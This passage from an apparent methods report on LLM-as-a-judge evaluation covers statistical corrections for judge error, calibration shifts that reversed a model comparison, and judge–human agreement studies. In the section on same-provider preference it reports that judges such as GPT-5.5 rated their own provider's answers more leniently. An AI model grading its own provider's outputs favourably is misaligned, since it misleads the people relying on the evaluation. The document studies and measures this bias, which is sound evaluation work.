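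The shop can easily run the judge on more replies, but that shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited test replies, the interval would be about ±6 points, because the shop's estimates of the judge's error rates would be no more precise. To narrow it further, people have to label more outputs. Lee and colleagues propose choosing the mix of correct and wrong outputs in the calibration set to suit the judge. For the shop, this would mean about 124 correct replies and 76 wrong ones, and would narrow the interval by only about a tenth of a point.

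### Whether the judge is worth using

The shop could also have ignored the judge and had its staff label 200 replies chosen at random. If 77 percent were correct, the interval would be about ±5.8 points, narrower than the corrected interval would be even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Random labelling may also be less work, because at that accuracy the staff would have to read about 430 random replies to find 100 wrong ones for the calibration set.

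Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone, assuming unlimited test outputs and the same number of human labels either way. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85. Even at 0.90, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the true accuracy is between 17 and 83 percent.

They then estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the seven was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

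Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues tested whether a judge's results ranked six models in the same order as human voters, randomly splitting the data into test and calibration sets 100 times. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw results never gave the right order, while the corrected results did 37 times. With GPT-4.1, the raw results were right 86 times and the corrected results only 46 times. GPT-4.1's errors had hardly affected the order, so the correction mostly added noise from a small calibration set. When 40 percent of the data was used for calibration instead of 10 percent, correction helped: the corrected results were right 75 times and the raw results 61 times.

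### Errors in both directions

People sometimes assume that a lenient judge always makes a system look better than it is. The shop's judge is lenient, in that it passes 30 percent of wrong replies, but it also fails 5 percent of correct ones. Which error has more effect on the pass rate depends on how many replies of each kind there are:

| True accuracy | Expected pass rate | Wrong replies that pass, per 1,000 replies | Correct replies that fail, per 1,000 replies |
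|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 150 | 25 |
| 77% | 80% | 69 | 38 |
| 86% | 86% | 43 | 43 |
| 95% | 92% | 15 | 48 |

The two errors cancel when θ equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86 percent. The pass rate is too high when θ is below this value and too low when θ is above it. For example, a perfect assistant would score about 95 percent.

The judge still passes 30 percent of the wrong replies in every row. At an accuracy of 86 percent, the pass rate is right only because the judge passes 43 wrong replies and fails 43 correct ones. Those 43 wrong replies can still reach customers.

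Real judges also produce pass rates that are too high in some cases and too low in others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judge Mistral Large passed 72 percent of one model's law answers, although only 33 percent were correct. Gemma 4 31B, another judge, passed 24 percent of the same model's engineering answers when 39 percent were correct. Its specificity on those answers was 0.89, but its sensitivity was only 0.48.

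### Youden's J

The denominator of the correction, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on whether the output is correct. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0. Its pass rate contains no information about accuracy, and the formula can't correct it because the denominator is zero.

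J also shows how much a judge shrinks the difference between two systems. If the judge has the same error rates for both, then

difference in pass rates = J × difference in true accuracy.

With the shop's J of 0.65, a new version of the assistant that is 10 points more accurate will appear only 6.5 points better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should therefore choose the judge with the highest J. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same ranking because it equals (J + 1)/2. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 92 percent with a reference answer and 65 percent with no documents, which correspond to J values of 0.84 and 0.30.

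Collot and colleagues compare two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3 percent of which contained one. Judge A caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. B had the higher accuracy, 90 percent to 85, because most of the responses were acceptable and B cleared more of those. A had the higher Youden's J, 0.61 to 0.49, because J is the sum of the two rates minus 1, which gives them equal weight however rare violations are.

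J alone doesn't determine which judge to use, though, because random variation also matters. Judge B flags fewer responses, so the share it flags varies less from sample to sample. By a rough calculation, both judges would detect a small difference between two models about equally well. In the paper's other example, the judge with the lower J would do somewhat better.

### Impossible results

With the shop's judge, the expected pass rate must lie between 30 percent, if every reply is wrong, and 95 percent, if every reply is correct. If the judge passed 97 percent, the formula would give an accuracy of 103 percent. This could happen by chance, or because the judge's error rates on the test replies differ from those in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues cut such values off at 0 or 100 percent, which keeps the estimate within the possible range but hides a sign that the error rates may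 differ.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies systems that recommend products or films, and uses a judge to check whether the recommended items are in the catalogue. For one film catalogue, the study estimated the judge's specificity from only three labelled items that were not in the catalogue. Three of the four corrected values came out below zero.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values were above 1, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was above 1. This probably happened because the researchers used the wrong formula. It takes a pass rate, but they seem to have entered the judge's accuracy. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, its accuracy is also 0.9, and the formula turns this into exactly 1.

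The same check works for oracles other than judges. If Datacurve's false-negative rate of 25 percent means that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro fail a quarter of correct patches, even a perfect system should score only about 75 percent, yet the best system scored 80.3 percent. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, 0.75 is the wrong value to use in the formula when correcting that system's score.

### Prediction-powered inference

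Prediction-powered inference, the main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many easily obtained predictions from a model. In one example, establishing that deforestation had occurred in the Amazon took 35 labelled plots of land without predictions from satellite images, and 21 with them.

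A judge's pass rate can be corrected by measuring how far off it is on a labelled sample and subtracting that amount from the pass rate on the full test set. Suppose the shop's staff label 200 randomly chosen replies and accept 154 of them, or 77 percent. The judge passes 146 of the replies the staff accepted and 14 of those they rejected, for a total of 160, or 80 percent. Its pass rate on the sample is 3 points too high, so the shop subtracts 3 points from the judge's 80 percent pass rate on the 1,000 test replies and gets 77 percent.

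The variance of this estimate is

(variance of the judge's verdict minus the human label)/m + p(1 − p)/n,

where m is the number of labelled replies and each verdict or label counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge and the staff disagree on only 22 of the 200 replies, so the difference between them is usually zero and varies less than the labels themselves. If the judge were poor, the difference would vary more than the labels, and the shop would do better to ignore the judge.

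Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a weight λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The method uses the weight that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets a weight close to 0. For the shop, the best weight is about 0.6.

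With the same 200 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 test replies, the methods would give the shop these approximate intervals:

| Method | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labelled replies only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of those replies that were correct, 77 percent, which is good evidence of the assistant's accuracy because the replies were sampled at random.

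Other methods estimate the accuracy and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with constraints and can also allow for a judge that performs better on some kinds of output than others.

### Precision against robustness

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prefer PPI++. They prove that with large samples even the original prediction-powered method always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. The gap is large for weak judges. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

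They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, in which people compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and 10 percent of them served as the calibration set. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average. Those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, so they hardly narrowed down the win rate.

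PPI++ helped little here either. By a rough calculation, the 41 to 49 human votes in the calibration set would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points on their own. The judges' J was at most 0.46 and often only 0.14, so adding their verdicts could narrow those intervals only a little.

Lee and colleagues accept that the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise. They prefer it because prediction-powered inference needs the labelled sample to resemble the test set, and it often doesn't. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators tend to collect them once and keep using them as the system changes.

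Suppose the shop improves its assistant until 95 percent of the replies are correct. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it now passes about 92 percent, which understates the assistant's accuracy instead of overstating it as before. If the shop still subtracts the 3 points it measured on the old replies, it gets 89 percent, which is 6 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.9175 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, which is 95 percent.

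In general, the error from an old labelled sample is (J − 1) times the change in accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a J of 0.6, a test set with 50 percent accuracy and calibration sets with accuracies from 25 to 75 percent. By this formula, prediction-powered inference would be off by up to 10 percentage points there, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased.

Chen and colleagues left such shifts to future work, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The original paper on prediction-powered inference extends the method to certain kinds of shift, but an evaluator has to know what has changed and adjust for it. If the shop can label a fresh random sample for each evaluation, PPI++ is the better choice. If it has only an old sample, it has to use the Rogan–Gladen correction and assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

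That last condition is hard to meet. A new version of the assistant may write longer replies or make subtler mistakes, and the judge may then miss more mistakes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style could change a judge's error rates. Fiedler tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between two models.

### How shared calibration reversed a comparison

The two models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. For each MMLU-Pro question, the judge saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the questions have an answer key, Fiedler could check every verdict and knew each model's true accuracy. Fiedler used one third of the questions for calibration and the rest as the test set.

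The experiment imitated a common situation in which a team has labelled the answers of its current model, Qwen, and wants to know whether a new model, Gemma 3, is better. To save work, the team estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from Qwen's answers and uses those estimates to correct both models' pass rates.

The table shows J for each model, followed by Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. PPI++ used labels for both models on half as many questions, so the total number of labels was the same.

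| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen | True difference | Raw pass rates | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
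| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction made Gemma 3 look 33 points less accurate, with an interval far from zero. A team that trusted this result would have confidently rejected the better model.

The error arose because the judge's sensitivity differed between the two models. Mistral Large passed 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's. As a result, it passed 82.6 percent of Qwen's answers overall and 69.9 percent of Gemma 3's, although Gemma 3 had more correct answers.

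The correction then used the judge's sensitivity (0.988) and specificity (0.395) on Qwen for both models, which is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on each. It gave Qwen an accuracy of (0.826 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383, or about 58 percent. It gave Gemma 3 an accuracy of (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.383, or about 24 percent, when the true figure was 76.6 percent. When two models share a calibration set, the corrected difference is the difference in pass rates divided by J, which was 0.383 here. The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and the correction made it about 2.6 times as large.

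The confidence interval gave no warning because it took for granted that Qwen's error rates applied to Gemma 3.

Gemma 4 31B also passed 74.6 percent of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, and 97.5 percent of Qwen's. Since both judges showed the same pattern, the cause was probably how Gemma 3 wrote its answers. Some of the rejections may even have been reasonable, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The judges had to assess the reasoning, but the answer key only shows whether the final answer was right.

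Separate calibration for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to use. In biology with Mistral Large, the Rogan–Gladen correction put the difference at −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The correction divides by the judge's J, which was only 0.094 for Gemma 3, so it magnified small errors about tenfold.

PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but made its lead about three times too large. Because J was so low, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the human-checked answers in the calibration set. Gemma 3 probably happened to have a bigger lead on those questions than on the rest, which would explain why the overestimate was nearly the same with both judges.

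### Warning signs

Fiedler suggests checking J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. This check would have worked in biology, where the difference in J was 0.289 with Mistral Large and 0.347 with Gemma 4 31B, and neither confidence interval included zero.

In mathematics it would not have. The models were practically tied, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 clearly behind. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity and specificity were both 6 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. By Fiedler's calculation, using Qwen's values for Gemma 3 lowered its estimated accuracy by about 5 points.

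Equal values of J don't guarantee equal error rates either. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 has the same J as one with those two values swapped, but it passes far more answers.

A comparison can also come out right by luck. In law, Mistral Large, as the judge, gave both models pass rates more than twice their true accuracy. The errors were so similar that they almost cancelled, and the difference in pass rates was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. Someone who looked only at that difference would not have noticed the judge's errors.

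Sharing labels between models doesn't let PPI++ avoid these problems. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses one model's labels to estimate another's accuracy, only a weight of 1/J gives an unbiased estimate, and that weight makes the method identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ gets its advantage in precision from labels for the model under test.

The same thing can happen when one model answers under different prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists. A follow-up prompt either asked the model to reconsider or put pressure on it, for example by expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. An automatic scorer combining fixed rules with a language model flagged responses that made unsupported claims.

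In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the reference labels 92 percent of the time. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of the acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. Each of these rates came from only 20 to 38 acceptable responses, and the differences between the rates were not statistically significant.

Crayton got clearer evidence from a direct comparison of 300 cases in which the same model had answered the same question under each prompt. Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and that smaller increase might have been zero. The study shows only that two automatic methods disagreed, because the reference labels came from another language model and may not be more accurate than the scorer.

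Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt. The test case was a stronger prompt that insisted the invented thing existed and asked for a direct answer. Its effect was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference labels. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the 300 pairs directly gave an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

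## Judges compared with human raters: medical conversations, summaries and legal reasoning

If two groups of people would label a calibration set differently, a judge has a different sensitivity and specificity against each group's labels, and correcting its pass rate gives two different answers. Several studies from 2026 had judges and people rate the same outputs, so their results can show how often this happens.

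### Medical answers to incomplete questions

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether language models detect when a medical question omits important information. Afrasyab, a physician, took the first 50 conversations from part of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of open-ended medical conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models then answered: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash.

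An answer passed if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. It failed if it was confident and definitive, as if the question had been complete. For example, GPT-5.5 failed for writing a detailed three-month plan for a user with mild postpartum depression without mentioning that important clinical information might be missing.

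The same four models then acted as judges of all 200 answers, although a content filter stopped Grok from grading two of them. The table shows the share of answers that each judge passed:

| Model that answered | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
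| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| All answers | 84% | 81% | 72% | 76% |

Three people labelled a sample of 50 answers without knowing which model had written each one or what the judges had decided. Two were independent clinicians, whom the study calls O and G, and the third was Afrasyab. Clinician O passed 52 percent of the answers, Afrasyab 54 percent and clinician G 70 percent. The judges' pass rates on the same 50 answers compare with the two clinicians' as follows, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

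| Judge | Pass rate | Points above clinician O | Points above clinician G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 32 (18 to 46) | 14 (4 to 26) |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 28 (13 to 42) | 10 (−2 to 22) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 20 (6 to 35) | 2 (−13 to 18) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 14 (2 to 27) | −4 (−18 to 9) |

All four judges were more lenient than clinician O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than clinician G. GPT-5.5 passed 25 of the 26 answers that O passed and 17 of the 24 that O failed. Its sensitivity against O was therefore 0.96 and its specificity 0.29, compared with a specificity of 0.40 against G. Correcting its 84 percent pass rate would give 52 percent with O's labels and 70 percent with G's.

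### Separating leniency from same-provider preference

GPT-5.5 passed 86 percent of its own answers, while the other judges passed 70 percent of them on average, a gap of 16 points. Some of this gap reflects general leniency. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models' answers, passing 83 percent of them compared with an average of 78 percent for the other judges. Subtracting these 5 points leaves 11 points that apply only to its own answers. This remaining gap looks like favouritism, and earlier research had found that models tend to rate their own writing highly.

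The same calculation gives Grok an adjusted preference of about 4 points in its own favour. Grok passed 74 percent of its own answers, 5 points fewer than the other judges did, but it was about 9 points stricter than they were on everyone else's answers. The adjusted preference is 11 points for Gemini and −2 for Opus 4.8.

To see whether chance could explain these results, Afrasyab matched the four judges with the four models in all 24 possible ways and calculated the preference for each matching. The true matching showed the strongest preference, which gives a p-value of 1/24 (about 0.04), the lowest this test can produce with four judges and four models. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant.

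The cause is also unclear. GPT-5.5 may prefer a certain style of answer, whoever writes it, and happen to write in that style. With only one model from each company, the study can't distinguish this from a preference for its own company's models.

Even so, the choice of judge affected the ranking. Afrasyab originally used GPT-5.5 as the only judge, and by its own verdicts GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest failure rate, 14 percent. According to the other three judges, its failure rate was 30 percent, which put it third, behind Grok. Some of that increase comes from removing GPT-5.5, the most lenient judge. But GPT-5.5 also came third when all four judges voted and when Afrasyab dropped any one of them.

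*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) found at most a small same-provider preference in a much larger comparison. The benchmark tests whether chatbots flatter users, claim to have feelings or do other things that may encourage emotional dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main judge, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same responses. Claude found fewer violations than GPT-5.4 for every model, but the difference was 5.6 points larger for models from Anthropic, Claude's developer. Part of this gap arose because Claude was relatively lenient towards any company's models with low violation rates, and most of the Anthropic models had low rates. About 4 points remained unexplained for the Claude Opus models.

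### Flawed deletions and few raters

Deleting half a message doesn't always produce a question that calls for caution. The 50 answers that people labelled came from 33 messages. Afrasyab reviewed these messages and found that 14 could still be answered and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. Twenty-four stopped in the middle of a word, which made the gap much more obvious than when a real patient forgets to mention a symptom. One message broke off partway through a question about whether a single line of cocaine was safe. Gemini pointed out that the question was incomplete, guessed the rest and advised against taking the cocaine. GPT-5.5, as the judge, failed this answer for being too definitive, though a doctor might well have accepted it.

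The flawed deletions probably don't explain the judges' leniency. The judges' average pass rate was 21 percentage points above the human majority's on all 50 answers, and 29 points above it on the 28 whose clinical questions really lacked necessary information. But Afrasyab alone decided which questions those were.

Afrasyab was also one of the three raters and funded the study through a company Afrasyab founded. The majority label largely reflects the views of Afrasyab and clinician O, who agreed on 47 of the 50 answers. The separate comparisons with O and G avoid this problem, but they involve only two clinicians, one much stricter than the other, so they can't show how lenient the judges are compared with clinicians in general.

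### What the right label is when people disagree

Clinicians O and G agreed on 37 of the 50 answers, or 74 percent. They would have agreed on many of them by luck, because both passed more than half. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

O passed 52 percent and G 70 percent, so by chance they would both pass an answer 36 percent of the time (0.52 × 0.70) and both fail it 14 percent of the time (0.48 × 0.30). Expected agreement by chance is therefore about 51 percent, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. O and Afrasyab had a kappa of 0.88. The four judges' kappas with O ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, so the best of them agreed with O about as well as G did.

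The clinicians can disagree without either being mistaken. As Afrasyab suggests, one doctor may think an assistant should ask for the missing facts before giving any advice, while another accepts conditional advice if the uncertainty is made clear. More labels would show how common each view is among doctors, but whoever runs the evaluation would still have to choose which view to apply. Until they do, the assistant has no single true accuracy for a judge to estimate.

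Disagreement between groups can be much larger than this. SummEval contains 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rate the same summaries. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

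The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as poorly as the judge did, so the judge wasn't missing something that the experts could see. When Narayanan replaced a judge model of 0.5 billion parameters with larger ones, up to 32 billion, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

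The two groups seem to have been rating different things. The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article a summary covered, but hardly at all on which system had written it. For the experts, the choice of system explained 18 to 34 percent of the variation in scores. These results don't prove which group judged quality correctly, but the crowdworkers' ratings can't show which system writes better summaries, because they barely differed across the 16 systems.

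Narayanan can't say why the groups differed, because they followed different procedures. The experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores the second time, which probably made them agree more with each other. The study also covers only one set of summaries and one family of judges.

### Reliability against validity

Ratings are reliable if repeated measurements or different raters give consistent results, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. The crowdworkers' ratings in SummEval were reliable but not valid for comparing systems. Judges can have the same problem, because models trained on similar text may agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with quality.

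In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases, the court considers in four steps whether there was an interference with free expression, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) compared the model's analyses with the court's. They recorded whether each step was present, rated how comprehensive it was, and rated the whole analysis for conciseness.

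The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for scores from 1 to 5. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, however, the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

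The evidence that the judges were bad at rating comprehensiveness is weaker than it appears from these figures. The students' scores were mostly 4 or 5, and two students' scores were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. When scores vary so little, small disagreements are enough to make both alpha and the correlations low.

It is possible to estimate how high the correlations could have been. If R is the reliability of a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

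kR / (1 + (k − 1)R),

and even a perfect judge can be expected to have a correlation of no more than the square root of this with the average. Narayanan used these formulas for SummEval and found a limit of about 0.91 for the crowdworkers, so noise can't explain a correlation of 0.03. If the students' alpha of 0.09 is taken as a rough estimate of R, their average has a reliability of about 0.23 and the limit is about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is fairly good by that standard.

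Raina and colleagues also found that the judges were not generally more lenient than the students. On comprehensiveness, all three judges gave slightly lower scores on average. The students and judges agreed on how best to instruct the model. Both gave the highest scores to analyses written with an expert's step-by-step instructions and the lowest to those written without any.

### When pooled ratings flatter the judge

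Researchers often combine people's ratings into a single label, such as the median, and compare how well the judge agrees with that label with how well people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison favours the judge, because taking a median reduces the effect of individual raters' quirks.

One example from He and colleagues is a set of 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. For those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. GPT-4 was compared with the median and the people with one another, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-4 judged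 difficult cases better than a person. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the agreement was 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant.

Testing an AI judge only on items that human raters dispute can also make it look better than people. Three people had rated how well summaries of computer code covered the code's content. On the summaries where all three ratings differed, people's agreement with the group was close to zero, inevitably, because the summaries were chosen for disagreement. GPT-4-turbo appeared to lead people by 0.43 on this measure. In a check by He and colleagues, one of the human raters then took the judge's place, and only the other two raters' scores determined which summaries were disputed. This person led by 0.39 to 0.48, so GPT-4-turbo's lead was no evidence of superior judgment.

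Across all items, the best judge from each of the original studies scored lower than a human rater measured the same way. The gap was large for the content of Java summaries (0.58 against 0.84) and small for the reasons in commit messages (0.75 against 0.78). Newer judges didn't consistently close the gap. On the Java summaries, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.59. Two methods that combine several judgments scored higher than the human baseline on code readability, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

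### Judges that match people

In other studies, judges agreed with people almost perfectly. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested tools that search code for security flaws. One flaw was in a login function that did extra work when an email address existed, so attackers could tell from the response time who had an account, even though the error message was the same for an unknown address as for a wrong password. The judge, GPT-5.4, had to decide whether any of a tool's findings described the known flaw. Two security researchers independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on every one, and the judge matched them on 48.

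The 96 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because by a rough calculation only about one in seven findings described the known flaw. A judge that rejected everything would have matched the researchers on about 43 of the 50. Better evidence comes from Liu and Böhme's review of every finding that the judge accepted in the whole study, which found only one that it should have rejected. Both of its errors among the 50 were rejections of correct findings, so the judge was, if anything, too strict.

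Huang and colleagues compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with six members of their research group on 90 chatbot responses. The judge agreed with a person 86.7 percent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time. The judge was compared with individual people rather than with a pooled label, which would have given it an advantage.

### Whether the difference lies in how checkable the criterion is

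The security judge had an official description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, and only had to decide whether a finding described the same problem. The medical judges had to decide how much uncertainty was appropriate without a reference to compare the answer with. Judges may therefore match human raters more closely when a criterion is easy to check.

But these two studies differ in many other ways. A better test is to change the criterion and keep the rest the same, which is roughly what Huang and colleagues did in a second study. They took 20 chatbot responses for each of nine kinds of undesirable behaviour, and two people labelled each response. This is how often they agreed on six of the nine:

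| Behaviour | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal facts, such as having a home | 95% | 97.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| Using tactics to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% |
| Failing to make clear that it is an AI | 80% | 80% |
| Deferring to the user's questionable claims | 80% | 70% |
| Flattering the user | 90% | 70% |

The top and bottom of the table fit the hypothesis. If a chatbot claims to have a home, anyone can point to the sentence. Flattery is harder to establish, because praise counts only if it goes beyond what the user's message deserves. Chance agreement doesn't explain the difference, since the judge's kappa was also lower for flattery (0.44) than for invented facts (0.95). Twenty responses per behaviour is a small sample, but this gap is too large to be due to sampling.

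The flattery result also shows that a judge can do poorly on a criterion that people find easy. Two people agreed about flattery 90 percent of the time, so they shared a standard that the judge didn't apply. Agreement with people also depended on which model was the judge. On tactics to prolong the conversation, GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for Claude. Huang and colleagues had revised their instructions until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each criterion, and GPT-5.4 may have interpreted the same words differently.

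The court cases provide less support than they first seem to. The judges matched the students 96 to 98 percent of the time on whether a step was present, which is easy to check, and much less well on how comprehensive it was. But the students found the step present about 98 percent of the time, so a judge that always answered yes would have matched them just as often. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the judges could spot a missing step. Because the students nearly always answered yes, their chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.14 on this question, although they agreed 97 percent of the time. Two people who each said yes at random 98 percent of the time would agree on about 96 percent of the steps.

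The commit messages are a counterexample. GPT-4 was much closer to the human baseline when judging whether a message explains why the code changed (0.75 against 0.78) than when judging whether it accurately describes what changed (0.41 against 0.65). The description seems easier to check, because the judge can compare it with the code. But perhaps it is easy to see whether a message gives a reason at all, while people disagree about how much detail a description needs.

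Checkability therefore explains part of the difference, but it is hard to tell in advance which criteria a judge can check reliably. An evaluator needs separate human labels for each criterion, because an overall agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria. In the second study, Claude's overall agreement was 82 percent, but its agreement was 97.5 percent on invented facts and 70 percent on flattery.

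### Why a panel of judges may not help

A natural remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. As with repeated verdicts from a single oracle, this doesn't help much unless the mistakes are largely independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. The nine judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

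For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. The average was 0.391. When k votes have an average correlation of φ, their mean has the same variance as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For these judges that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort would help very little, because the formula can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

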